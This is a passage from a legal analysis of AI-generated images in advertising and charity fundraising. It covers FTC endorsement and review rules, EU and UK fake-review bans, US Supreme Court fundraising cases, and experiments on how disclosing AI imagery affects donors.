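A shop might advertise a real dress on an AI-generated model. Buyers look at a model partly to see how the cloth hangs and where the hem falls. If the software made up these details, the picture may misrepresent the dress, and the ordinary rules apply. If the shop has checked the fit against a real woman of the same size and the picture is accurate, some shoppers would still object, perhaps because they want models to have paid work or do not want to compare themselves with an invented body. Under the *Algoma* decision, the FTC would have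 to ask whether these objections affect what people buy, but not whether they are reasonable. Without evidence that they do, the shop probably does not violate deception law by failing to disclose that the model is AI-generated.

A potter might make every pot by hand in a rented unit beside a motorway while her website shows an AI-generated picture of a stone barn with a wood-fired kiln. Her claim that the pots are handmade is true, but if she uses an electric kiln, the picture misrepresents how she fires them, and some buyers pay more for wood-fired pots. Those buyers could rely on the reasoning in *Royal Milling* even if the firing made no difference to the pots. A photograph of another potter's barn would mislead them just as much, so the deception does not depend on the picture being AI-generated.

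The potter's customers may be more likely than most to mind AI itself, since they pay extra for handmade things. But paying extra for a handmade pot doesn't show that they also value handmade pictures of pots. Kraft lost a similar argument about the calcium in its cheese slices, but there the FTC had evidence that buyers would prefer a slice with more calcium. The FTC would need evidence that the potter's customers would prefer a photographed barn to an AI-generated one.

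An airline that uses an AI-generated beach to sell the general idea of winter sun, without naming a place, does not mislead anyone about where they are going. But a resort that publishes a generated picture of its own beach can mislead travellers, even if the width of the sand and the colour of the water are exactly right. Travellers usually cannot inspect a beach before they pay, so they rely on a photograph as a record of what was in front of a camera.

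If the resort adds the caption "See for yourself", it is offering the picture as proof. An American lawyer could then rely on the *Colgate* decision without showing that travellers dislike AI. Without the caption, the lawyer would have to argue that a realistic picture of a named beach implicitly invites travellers to treat it as proof, as many probably would. A European authority would have a harder time because it would need to show that the average traveller would have decided differently, and testimony from guests who found the beach exactly as pictured would help little.

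## Synthetic people as endorsers and reviewers

A company that shows a satisfied customer is nearly always offering that person as proof, which is not always true of a resort that shows a picture of its beach. Buyers discount what a seller says about its own goods and pay more attention to people who have used them. Software can now generate any number of such people, with faces, voices and life stories. The law on false testimonials predates this software and treats most invented customers as deceptive. It does not cover everyone who appears in an advertisement, so the role a synthetic person plays matters a great deal.

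### Models, actors and endorsers

The main American source is the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides. An *endorsement* is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The FTC treats testimonials the same way. The Guides explain how the agency interprets Section 5 but are not binding law, so the FTC still has to prove deception in a lawsuit.

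A generated woman in an advertisement for a coat could be any of the following:

- **A model.** She wears the coat and expresses no view of it. The endorsement rules do not apply, although the picture must still show the coat accurately.
- **An actor in an evident scene.** In the FTC's example, two shoppers in a supermarket discuss a detergent and one decides to try it. Viewers can tell that the conversation is fictional, so it is not an endorsement.
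- **An endorser.** She appears to report her own opinion or experience, for example by telling the camera that the coat has lasted three winters.

Whether a generated presenter counts as an endorser usually depends on the script. In one FTC example, a well-known actor hosts an infomercial for a home fitness machine. If the actor calls it the most effective machine they have ever tried, that is an endorsement, even if they are reading from a script. If they only explain which muscles it exercises and how much it costs, it is not. An unfamiliar announcer who praises a painkiller on the manufacturer's behalf is not an endorser either. The same should apply to a generated presenter who plainly speaks for a shop.

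A person can endorse a product without saying anything about it. A famous golfer who silently hits one brand of ball in a commercial is endorsing that brand. A popular player whom a developer pays to stream its video game endorses the game just by appearing to enjoy it. A generated stranger smiling in a coat is therefore a model rather than an endorser, but generated footage of a recognisable golfer smiling in the same coat could be an endorsement.

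### Invented endorsers and virtual influencers

In 2023 the FTC widened its definition of an endorser to include anyone who "could be or appear to be" an individual, group or institution. One commenter said that if the agency only wanted to cover virtual influencers, it should say so. The FTC replied in the notice announcing the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), that it also intended the new words to cover non-existent organisations and the writers of fake reviews.

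A *virtual influencer* is a computer-generated fictional character that companies use instead of a human influencer, mostly on social media. Followers who know the character is fictional are not deceived about that. Whether the character is an endorser depends on whose opinion followers think they are hearing. A character that a shop creates and presents as its mascot is a spokesperson, not an endorser. If an independent studio runs the character and accepts the shop's money, followers may take the praise as the studio's own view. The studio would then probably have to hold that view and disclose the payment.

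Claims of physical experience are riskier. When a virtual influencer says a cream cleared her skin, followers know she is not real, but some may still conclude that the cream has worked for real people. The advertiser would need evidence that the cream clears skin.

### What the Guides require of a customer

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. If the advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been a genuine user when they gave the endorsement. An invented person has no opinions and has never used anything, so even mild praise attributed to one, such as "I quite like this coat", is false.

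The advertiser is also responsible for what a testimonial implies about the product, and needs the same evidence for it as for its own claims. If a customer describes a key feature, viewers are likely to assume that the experience is typical. In the FTC's example, three customers report saving $100, $125 and $150 a month with a heat pump, although fewer than 20 per cent of buyers save $100 or more. Adding "Results not typical" would not be enough. The FTC tested that wording and a stronger version in other advertisements, and neither adequately changed how people understood the ads. A real customer's true account of wearing a coat for three winters can therefore mislead buyers if most of the coats wear out after one.

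An advertiser must also disclose any connection to an endorser that could affect the endorser's credibility and that a significant minority of the audience would not expect. Viewers expect a company to pay a film star for a television commercial, so that needs no disclosure, but they may not expect it to have paid an ordinary person who praises a product on social media. If the customer is invented, even a "paid partnership" notice is misleading, because it suggests that the company paid a real person.

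Advertisers have more freedom when the customer is real and only the face is generated. The FTC allows someone else's image to accompany a real testimonial if it does not misrepresent a material attribute of the person who gave it. In its examples, an advertiser may not illustrate genuine reviews of an acne treatment with stock photographs of people with near-perfect skin, or pair a reading programme review from a seven-year-old's parent with a picture of a child who looks four. If the advertisement suggests that the person on screen is the customer, it must also clearly disclose that they are not. A generated face that meets these conditions should be as acceptable as a stock photograph.

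Experts have to meet a higher standard. Someone presented as an expert must have the relevant qualifications and must have used them to evaluate the product. *Falske læger på YouTube står bag 100.000 vildledende videoer* (Rasmussen, 2026), an August report for the Danish fact-checking organisation TjekDet, describes a generated doctor, Sofie Larsen, who advised older men about enlarged prostates in 21 YouTube videos. Some generated doctors only gave advice, while others tried to sell medicine. Under the American rules, the sellers' videos would be false expert endorsements, because a generated doctor has no medical training and has examined nothing. Consumer law applies much less to videos that sell nothing, even when the advice is bad.

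### The rule on reviews and testimonials

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) has also been binding in the United States since October 2024. The FTC can seek civil penalties from businesses that break it, which matters more since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling ended the agency's usual way of obtaining refunds.

The agency's first draft would have banned testimonials by anyone who "does not exist". Two trade associations objected that this would catch harmless speech such as satirical reviews. The FTC was unsure how many satirical reviews there were, but it recognised that the wording could also ban virtual influencers. The final rule therefore prohibits a review or testimonial only if it materially misrepresents, expressly or by implication:

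- that the reviewer or customer exists;
- that they have used or otherwise had experience with the product, service or business; or
- what that experience was.

Using a generated customer who passes for a real one misrepresents that the person exists, and usually breaks the other two parts of the rule as well. Using a character that everyone knows to be fictional does not mislead anyone about whether the character exists.

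The knowledge required for liability depends on the business's role. The ban on writing, creating or selling a false testimonial has no knowledge requirement, so it applies both to a shop that generates fake customers to endorse its own products and to an agency that generates them for clients. A shop that only publishes a testimonial about its products is liable if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. Some commenters wanted the FTC to require actual knowledge, and a consumer organisation wanted no knowledge requirement, but the FTC kept the "knew or should have known" standard.

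The FTC's examples of warning signs that should prompt a business to investigate include many reviews within a very short time and reviews that describe the wrong product. A business that supplies the words of a testimonial should have a reasonable basis for believing they are true of the person speaking. A shop would have trouble meeting that standard if it sent its agency a script and received a video of a customer it had never heard of.

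To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the business knew, or that the circumstances made it fair to infer that it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the rule was issued, and Arnold & Porter (2026) put it at $53,088 in January 2026. One commenter asked whether that meant about $50,000 for each fake review. The FTC replied that courts would decide how to count violations and could set much lower amounts.

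Websites that merely host reviews written by others are exempt from the parts of the rule on buying reviews and publishing testimonials. A retailer that copies a customer's review into its advertising is no longer just hosting it, because the review has become a testimonial.

### Radio hosts, a review writer and ten letters

The best precedent for an invented customer is a case about endorsements by real people. In 2019 Google hired the American radio company iHeartMedia to have its presenters promote the Pixel 4 phone. According to the FTC, Google supplied a script in which the presenters described their own experience with the phone, but refused iHeartMedia's requests for phones. The FTC and several states settled with both companies, which agreed to pay the states about $9.4 million.

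The presenters were real people, and some might have liked the phone, but their testimonials were false because they described using it when they had not. An AI-generated customer is a clearer case because the person is invented too. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* calls the settlement probably the closest analogy but notes that no case directly addresses AI-generated customers.

The FTC complained that Rytr's tool let a user type a few words and receive a detailed review with specifics the user had never supplied. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the agency's chairman, dissented from the case. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

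The FTC announced ten warning letters about reviews on the same day it announced that it had set the order aside, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The agency is reluctant to hold toolmakers liable for what customers might do, but that does not protect every software company. The rule still bans selling fake reviews, so a firm that delivers finished reviews by invented customers faces a much greater risk of liability than one that sells a general writing assistant.

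The FTC did not name the ten companies. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the examples in the published letter were paying employees for five-star reviews from their friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people with no experience of the company. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the rule. In May 2026, the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued the business Premium Home Service and its owner. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the plaintiffs alleged violations of the rule and other laws and asked for civil penalties.

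### Advertisements that look like customers' own videos

Many AI-generated customers appear in vertical videos that imitate the clips people post of themselves. For example, a woman might talk into her phone in a parked car, with the picture shaking a little, and mention a coat. Such a video can mislead viewers by suggesting that she exists and that the video is not an advertisement.

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), announced in December 2015, addresses the second problem. Even if its product claims are all true, an advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source and this is likely to affect their behaviour. That effect can be as small as people interacting with an advertisement they would otherwise have ignored, or finding its claims more credible.

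In the agency's older cases, advertisers produced this effect on paper and television. In a 1990s case, a bookseller posted what looked like a book review torn from a magazine, with a ragged left edge, page numbers and part of an unrelated article on the back. A small attached note had the recipient's first name and the message "Try this. It works! J." In a 1989 case, a commercial for sunglasses posed as an investigative consumer programme about whether they were an innovation or a "rip-off".

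The shaky camera and the parked car, like the torn edge and the note from "J.," suggest that the message comes from an ordinary person with nothing to sell.

An advertisement can blend into a feed without being deceptive. The FTC gives the example of a picture of a sports car with an invitation to come and drive it, which people would recognise as an advertisement even among news stories. A generated video with a price and a "Shop now" button may be just as recognisable, which would give the advertiser a good answer to a complaint about format. But viewers may still believe that the woman in it is a real customer.

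Different notices therefore correct different false beliefs. An "Advertisement" label discloses that a seller is behind the video, but viewers may still think the speaker is a real customer, since many advertisements feature them. If the label reads only "AI-generated", viewers may still think an enthusiastic buyer made the video. In 1967, the FTC warned that some advertisements imitate articles so exactly that even the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" does not prevent the deception.

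The FTC only has to show that a significant minority of reasonable viewers believe they are watching a customer. An advertiser might argue that viewers already assume everyone in such videos is a paid performer, and the FTC's case is harder if most do. But that argument is awkward for an advertiser that presumably chose this style because it persuades people better than an ordinary commercial.

### Europe and the Danish advertisements

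European law is stricter in that the EU and the United Kingdom have added fake reviews to their lists of practices that are always unfair. Under the EU directive, a trader may not submit false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product, or commission anyone else to do so. It also may not claim that its reviews come from real buyers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check.

The British act defines a fake review as one that purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not. It also bans offering traders services for producing fake reviews, so a company that marketed a tool for that purpose could face more legal trouble in Britain than Rytr now does in the United States.

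The EU ban mentions endorsements as well as reviews, so it could cover an invented customer in a paid advertisement even if that is not a "review". Both lists also prohibit a trader from falsely presenting itself as a consumer. If none of these applied, the ordinary test for misleading practices still would. In Britain, the CAP Code also requires advertisers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, along with contact details for the person who gave it, unless the testimonial is obviously fictitious.

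*Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Illegal on several levels"), a November 2026 article for TjekDet (Juul, 2026), describes Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated people posed as happy customers and recommended various services with invented stories. TjekDet had often seen this method in foreign scams, but now found legitimate Danish companies using it. It showed three examples to the Danish Consumer Council, Forbrugerrådet Tænk, which considered all three misleading and the marketing illegal.

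The council is a consumer organisation, so its assessment is not a ruling, and three examples do not show how common the practice is. Its legal assessment is still convincing, because inventing a customer is close to a typical case of what the EU ban covers.

The companies replied that outside agencies had made and placed the advertisements, which may explain the invented customers but is a weak defence. Under the directive, an authority can have a misleading practice stopped without proving that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. The ASA took a similar view in the Stripe & Stare case. The companies would have a better argument in the United States if they had merely published the testimonials and had no reason to doubt them. Even there, a business takes a considerable risk if it never asks who its satisfied customers are.

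Danish authorities act against false claims of independence. Juul (October 2026) reported in *Virksomhed bag 'Bedst i test'-hjemmesider betaler bøde på 400.000 kroner* that a company behind "best in test" websites was paying a fine of 400,000 kroner, roughly €54,000. The American rule likewise bans businesses from presenting websites they control as independent reviewers of their own products.

### Cloned celebrities

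Unlike a generated customer, a generated celebrity depicts a real person, and the falsehood is that this person uses or recommends the product. The American rule covers this under celebrity testimonials, and the ASA takes the same view in its guidance. Mark Cuban, an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*, told the FTC that he had received more than 100 emails from people who had bought fake products because of advertisements misusing his or his fellow investors' images. Celebrities can often sue over such advertisements themselves.

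Even if an actor has licensed a digital double, the double's endorsements must be true of the actor. If the double says that a coat is the warmest the actor has ever worn, the actor must have worn the coat and must believe this. When both are true, it should make little difference that software produced the performance, just as an endorsement can be honest when the endorser reads from a script. An advertiser could not honestly use a dead actor's double to praise a coat that went on sale after the actor's death.

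### The woman who wore the coat for three winters

Picture (e) shows a generated woman who says she has worn the coat for three winters. Without a label, it is the clearest violation among the six pictures, because she appears to be a real customer but does not exist. The shop created the testimonial, so the American rule applies regardless of what the shop knew. The shop would also struggle to avoid a penalty by claiming ignorance, since it knew it had invented her. In Europe, the bans on fake reviews and on posing as a consumer probably apply, and a British shop could not give the ASA her contact details.

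The shop might have laboratory tests showing that the coat lasts five winters. Her statement about durability would then be accurate, but the testimonial would still be deceptive, because under the Colgate ruling a seller may not invent praise even for a good product.

Adding "AI-generated" in small print is unlikely to correct the impression that a real customer used the product. Loeb & Loeb would not be surprised if the FTC reached the same conclusion. Viewers may miss the label, especially on a phone, or may think it means that software animated a real customer's review. The label may satisfy a separate duty, such as New York's requirement to disclose a synthetic performer, without making the testimonial true.

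A prominent notice that reads "This woman is AI-generated and is not a customer" would come much closer to preventing deception, if viewers saw it while she was speaking. She would then be clearly fictional, and "three winters" would be the shop's own claim, for which it would need evidence. But it would be strange to run a testimonial that contradicts the notice, and the shop can get most of the benefit more simply by having her present its test results as a spokesperson or by asking someone who has owned the coat for three years to review it.

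## Synthetic images in charitable appeals

Donors receive no product that they can compare with the picture in an appeal. Someone who buys a coat because an invented customer praised it will eventually learn how long the coat lasts, but someone who gives $30 to feed a child will probably never meet the child. A charity that helps nobody can send the same thank-you letter as one that helps thousands. A misleading appeal can run for years before anyone complains, and the picture may be the only evidence of the cause that a donor ever sees.

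A *charitable solicitation* is a request for a gift to a good cause. As with advertising, the legal question is whether people come to believe something false that affects what they do. But different officials enforce the rules, and the US Constitution protects a charity's appeal more strongly than a shop's advertisement.

### Who can act against a misleading appeal

The FTC Act applies to organisations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so the FTC generally cannot sue a genuine charity for deception. It can sue a sham charity, which calls itself non-profit but exists to enrich the people who run it. In 2015 the FTC, all fifty states and the District of Columbia sued four linked cancer charities that had raised more than $187 million. According to the complaint, most of the money went to the operators, their relatives and friends, and hired fundraisers.

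The FTC can also act against companies that charities hire to raise money. Its guide *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?* explains that a charity making its own calls is exempt from the agency's rule on telephone selling. But since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the rule has covered for-profit telemarketers who call on a charity's behalf.

That regulation, the *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (eCFR, 2010), defines "material" to include anything likely to affect a person's choice about a charitable contribution. It bans false or misleading statements that induce a gift. It also forbids telemarketers to misrepresent, directly or by implication:

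- the nature, purpose or mission of the organisation;
- whether the gift is tax deductible;
- what the gift will pay for;
- how much of it will go to the charity or to a particular programme;
- the terms of any prize promotion;
- any person's or government body's connection with the charity or endorsement of it.

The rule covers only campaigns that use the telephone, so it generally does not apply to an Instagram appeal with a "Donate" button. But its list is a good guide to what the FTC thinks donors care about, and the list does not include whether the person shown in an appeal exists. A case against a telemarketer who invented a child would have to rely on the general ban on false statements or, if donors were told the money was for that child, on the item about what the gift will pay for.

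States handle most enforcement against genuine charities. Nearly all require charities and professional fundraisers to register and report their fundraising costs, and attorneys general can sue over fraudulent appeals. Federal prosecutors can also charge dishonest fundraisers with mail or wire fraud, as the government told the Supreme Court in its *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission*.

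### Fee caps and fraud suits

The Supreme Court gives charitable appeals full First Amendment protection because a request for money usually comes with information and argument about a cause. Ordinary advertising receives weaker protection. The court developed this rule in four fundraising cases, none of which involved a picture.

In *Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down an Illinois village's rule barring charities from collecting door to door unless they spent at least 75 per cent of their receipts on charitable purposes. A group that spends heavily on research or on informing the public may fail such a test without cheating anyone.

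Maryland's more flexible version capped fundraising costs at 25 per cent of the money raised, but let officials make exceptions for charities that could not raise money under the cap. The court rejected this too in *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984), because high costs are not a reliable sign of fraud.

North Carolina went beyond limiting professional fundraisers' fees and required them to tell people, before asking for money, what percentage of their recent collections had gone to charity. In *Riley v. National Federation of Blind* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both requirements. The state had argued that it was only compelling a statement of fact. The court answered that a compelled fact burdens speech just as a compelled opinion does, so the disclosure requirement had to survive "exacting First Amendment scrutiny". It said the state could instead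 publish the figures itself and prosecute fraud.

The fourth case tested such a prosecution. VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans, had hired Telemarketing Associates under a contract that let the company keep 85 per cent of what it raised in Illinois. Between 1987 and 1995 the company collected about $7.1 million and kept slightly more than $6 million. Its callers talked about food baskets, rent and job training for veterans. A caller told one woman who asked about costs that "90% or more goes to the vets".

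In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously revived the Illinois attorney general's fraud claim, which the state courts had dismissed because they saw it as another attack on high fees. A high fee is not fraud, and neither is failing to mention it. But the First Amendment does not protect a fundraiser who makes false statements designed to mislead donors about how their money will be used. The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the company had committed fraud.

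The court was reassured by how much Illinois had to prove. The state had to show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement about a material fact, intended to mislead the listener and succeeded. It also needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The FTC does not have to prove that a shop intended to mislead customers or succeeded in doing so. A charity that fails to notice a detail its image generator added is therefore probably safer than a jeweller who makes the same mistake. The knowledge requirement would not protect a charity that invents a child, because the charity knows the child isn't real.

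### Could a state require an AI label on every appeal?

In *Riley*, the Supreme Court struck down a required fee disclosure even though it was true and relevant to donors. A mandatory "AI-generated" notice would also compel a factual statement, so a state that required one on every charitable appeal would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to an important purpose. That would be hard because the rule would also cover images that deceive nobody, such as a cartoon polar bear.

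In *Riley* the justices also expected that many people would hang up when they heard the percentage, before the fundraiser could explain it. Charities could object to an AI label on the same ground, since experiments suggest that it can make an appeal less credible. The state would reply that donors who react this way must care about the information. Both points would be right, so evidence that a label matters to donors does not settle whether the government may require it.

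The law allows some compelled disclosures. The court indicated in *Riley* that a state could require fundraisers to reveal that they are professionals, and the Telemarketing Sales Rule requires callers to name the charity and say that they are asking for a gift. A short printed disclosure also interferes less with an appeal than a statement at the start of a phone call.

A law requiring a notice would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if it applied only when an appeal presents a realistic generated person as someone the charity helps. It would then target the appeals most likely to mislead. Such a law would overlap with fraud law, but the state would not need to prove intent. Courts have usually been more willing to uphold required factual notices in commercial advertising, so a state could more easily require a label on an advertisement than on a charitable appeal.

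### British rules

The EU directive and the British act of 2024 concern traders and products, so they do not generally cover a charity that only asks for a gift, although they can apply when it sells something. In Britain, most complaints about appeals go to the Fundraising Regulator, an independent body that charities fund through a levy, or to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA).

The regulator's current Code of Fundraising Practice has applied since 1 November 2025. It requires fundraising to be legal, open, honest and respectful, and forbids charities from misleading people through omission, inaccuracy, ambiguity or exaggeration. These rules are general enough to cover generated images as well as photographs.

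The ASA's best-known rulings on charity pictures concern shock, not whether the scenes really happened. In 2003 it ruled against the children's charity Barnardo's over an image of a newborn baby with a cockroach in its mouth. In 2008 it rejected hundreds of complaints about a Barnardo's television commercial that showed violence against a teenage girl, because the charity's purpose justified the distress. The rulings on the robot dog and on Henry's Boots, which were based on missing evidence, are a better guide for appeals that show invented beneficiaries.

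The filmmakers The Saltways surveyed 116 British charity professionals between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 94 per cent were unclear about their disclosure obligations. More than half of those who used AI imagery were not labelling it, according to the International Broadcasting Trust's *Charities are using AI images. Most of them haven't told anyone*. Charity Digital's *AI image guidelines for charities* puts the share using such images at 16.4 per cent, or about 19 people, so the labelling figure is less reliable.

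### What has to be true for a donor

A donor who responds to an appeal usually believes that the need exists, that the money will go towards it and that the person in the picture is real. The law is most settled on where the money goes, since both *Madigan* and the telemarketing rule deal with it directly. A false picture of the need is also easy to condemn. A charity that shows starving children in a district where families are poor but have enough to eat misrepresents the need, just as the coat shop misrepresented its coat by showing a thicker weave.

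It is harder to judge whether inventing the person in the picture is material. A donor who gives to flood victims may get what she wanted if the flood is real and the money arrives, even if the woman on the poster never existed. But donors can rarely check either, and they may treat the person as evidence of both. Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals, drew this reaction with its AI-generated images. NewNeuromarketing quotes a commenter who wondered how anyone could believe that donations were feeding hungry children if the charity could not get a real photograph of one.

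The commenter's reasoning is not conclusive, because a dishonest charity can photograph a real child and then not feed her. But buyers in the *Algoma* lumber case did not have to justify their preferences, and there is no obvious reason to require donors to justify theirs.

*Public Perception of AI-Generated Charity Appeals* reports a survey by the charity evaluator Give.org in which 55 per cent of participants said they would be discouraged from giving to an appeal with AI-generated images if they knew that no staff member had checked it for accuracy. This is better evidence that donors care about accuracy than that they care about AI. The survey is also limited because people often predict their own behaviour badly.

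### What donors do when they know

Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, found that people who knew an appeal's images were AI-generated were less willing to give. They attributed this to weaker empathy and less anticipated guilt about not giving.

Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, ran three online experiments in the United States. In the first, 226 people saw an appeal with an image of an aid recipient, which the researchers had made with the image generator DALL-E 3. Some were also told that AI had generated the image. They rated the appeal's credibility at 3.56 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.19 for the others, and liked the appeal less. In the second experiment, with 360 people and an appeal for the wildlife charity WWF, the effect was weaker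 among people who regarded AI as more like a human than a machine.

In the third experiment, which used real money, the researchers told 180 people that a few of them would receive a $2 bonus and asked how much of it they would give to WWF. People who saw the caption "Generated by artificial intelligence" offered $1.20 on average. The others offered $1.61, but their caption credited a professional wildlife photographer, although AI had generated that picture too. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from disclosing AI and how much from the false credit. It is better evidence that a false photographer's credit is material than that failing to disclose AI is.

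The size of the difference is also doubtful. The reported standard deviations, which measure how widely the amounts varied, are 1.32 and 1.35. Amounts between $0 and $2 cannot produce a standard deviation much above 1, so the paper must have misreported either the figures or the scale. The result was also barely statistically significant.

A generated picture does not always reduce giving. *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?* (Song and Song, 2026) found that AI-generated appeals were more credible than human-made ones, and led to higher donation intentions, when they included concrete predictions about the future. Donors may think software is good at forecasts and bad at sympathy. If so, whether AI matters to them depends on what the appeal uses it for.

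### A picture that stands for a need

A charity can use a generated picture as a symbol, such as a cartoon animal or a drawing of hands around an empty bowl. Viewers won't think the bowl belongs to a real person, so the picture is lawful as long as the charity does not exaggerate the need. Such pictures can also be effective. The University of Cincinnati's *How AI might help nonprofits* (2025) describes research in which participants compared photographs of children cuddling cats with an obviously artificial cartoon that carried the line "Save a Bird, Adopt a Cat". They liked the joke and did not seem to mind how the researchers had made the picture.

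Charities more often use realistic images. Researchers at the University of East Anglia collected 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations for a report published in March 2026 and found that nearly 70 per cent looked like photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, appearing in 51 images, many of which showed children.

If a realistic image shows a child without a name or story, viewers will probably take her as an example of the children the charity helps. If that example is accurate, it would be difficult to prove that the false impression that she is real changed anyone's gift. But image generators often show more severe need than those children face. A charity that serves lunches in ordinary schools may ask for a picture of a hungry pupil and receive one of a skeletal toddler in rags.

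Arsenii Alenichev of the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp has found a large collection of AI-generated "poverty porn" pictures for sale. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, notes that the sellers clearly mark them as AI, so the buyers are not deceived. But donors may be, because a charity can buy a labelled picture and publish it without the label. In a comment in *The Lancet Global Health*, researchers criticised global health organisations that had used AI to make such pictures for their campaigns. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* accepts that AI might be defensible as a way to save money during severe funding cuts, but objects to the return of old stereotypes.

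Deception law covers only part of this objection. It can stop a charity from showing a famine that does not exist, but not from repeating the stereotype of the sad African child where the need is real. Nor is the software solely responsible for such images. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* reports Alenichev's point, made as devil's advocate, that global health photographers have worked for decades from briefs that asked for the same images of suffering. If charities are asked to publish their AI prompts, perhaps they should also be asked to publish their photographers' briefs.

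### A face that protects a real person

In April 2023 Amnesty International published AI-generated images of police violence in Colombia. One showed riot police gripping a screaming girl who was holding a Colombian flag. Amnesty had labelled the images as AI-generated and explained that it did not want to expose real protesters. Critics said the pictures could confuse people and would damage Amnesty's credibility, and Amnesty quickly withdrew them, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

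Amnesty's reason applies equally to fundraising, although it was campaigning rather than raising money for a named person. A photograph can expose a refugee or an abused child to danger, and it may stay online long after the child has grown up. Being photographed can also be a painful reminder of what happened. A parent who depends on a charity for food cannot easily refuse its photographer.

Suppose a charity tells a real woman's story, with her permission, beside a generated face. The woman, her need and the use of the money are all real, so donors are wrong only about what she looks like. If the charity followed the FTC's guidance on pairing a genuine testimonial with somebody else's photograph, the image would have to show her age and injuries accurately. The charity should also tell donors that the face is not hers, which does the appeal little harm because protecting her privacy reflects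 well on the charity. NewNeuromarketing suggests the notice "AI-generated image. Help us protect children's privacy".

Labelling an image as AI-generated may prevent deception but still leave people angry. The East Anglia researchers found that charities had properly captioned 85 per cent of the images in the study, and that the public often criticised them anyway. Of more than 400 comments, 141 were about AI ethics and authenticity and 122 about image quality, while only 80 discussed the cause. Many donors wanted an "authentic witness" more than they wanted to protect the privacy of the person pictured. The comments cannot show how much money the charities lost, since most donors never comment, but they do show that AI images may draw discussion away from causes such as famine.

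Amnesty had more to lose than most charities because its supporters rely on it to establish what happened, and a government accused of violence can point to one invented picture to cast doubt on the real ones. The University of Lucerne's *Fundraising campaigns with AI images and the debate on ethics* (2025) reports a similar argument by the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger, who says that generated images are deceptive and destroy the trust that aid organisations depend on. That seems too sweeping when a clearly labelled generated face protects a real woman's identity. But a charity can usually protect her just as well with a drawing or a photograph from behind, and neither looks like an attempt to deceive. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026) recommends stylised images over photorealistic ones, and advises charities to let the communities they depict review the prompts and approve the pictures.

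### A child with a name and a story

Suppose a charity that digs wells publishes a realistic picture of a boy and writes that Tomás, aged seven, walks four hours a day for water. Software generated the picture, and an employee made up the name, the age and the walk.

The charity could argue that Tomás stands for hundreds of real boys and that every gift helps to pay for a real well. Colgate similarly argued that its cream could really shave sandpaper, and the answer is much the same, because the charity has presented a boy who does not exist as evidence to donors. The appeal also makes express claims about the boy, whereas a picture without a caption would leave his identity open.

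There is fairly strong evidence that an individual child's story matters to donors. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much after reading about one named girl, Rokia, as after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions. Charities tell individual stories because they know this. A charity that invented a boy to raise more money would therefore find it awkward to argue that his existence made no difference.

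A state would still have to prove fraud. Its case would be strongest if the appeal promised that a gift would bring water to Tomás, because that is a false statement about how the money will be used. If the appeal only asked for help for "children like Tomás", the state would need to prove that donors relied on his being real.

An "AI-generated image" label would not correct the deception, because many readers would assume Tomás was a real boy whose face the charity was protecting. The charity has to say he is fictional, for example by explaining that it based the story on interviews with several families.

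### A disaster that looks like this one

After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, the BBC found social media accounts asking for cryptocurrency beside an AI-generated picture of a firefighter holding a rescued child. The firefighter had six fingers on one hand. The appeal itself was a more serious deception than the picture, because the accounts had no evident connection with any relief work. A genuine photograph would have made the fraud more convincing.

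A genuine relief charity might be tempted to use AI-generated images if it launched an appeal before its photographers arrived. Donors who see a collapsed hospital will assume that a hospital has collapsed. If none has, the charity has misrepresented the need, and people may give to this disaster instead of a worse one. Even if the image is roughly accurate, donors are likely to take it for a real photograph, as travellers would a picture of a resort's beach. The case for a notice is stronger for disaster appeals than for resorts, because pictures of damage are one of the main ways people judge how bad a distant disaster is.

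Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, tested generated pictures of flooded and burning American cities on 2,580 people. They asked how willing people were to make personal sacrifices for the climate, such as paying more for petrol, but did not measure donations. In the first two experiments, realistic pictures made people feel more afraid, sad and pressured, but persuaded them no better than the text alone.

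The third experiment, with 1,494 people, compared plain text with the same text beside an unlabelled or labelled picture. Average willingness, on a seven-point scale, was:

| What people saw | Willingness |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Unlabelled picture, taken for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Labelled picture | 4.6 |
| Unlabelled picture, suspected of being AI-generated or uncertain | 4.3 |

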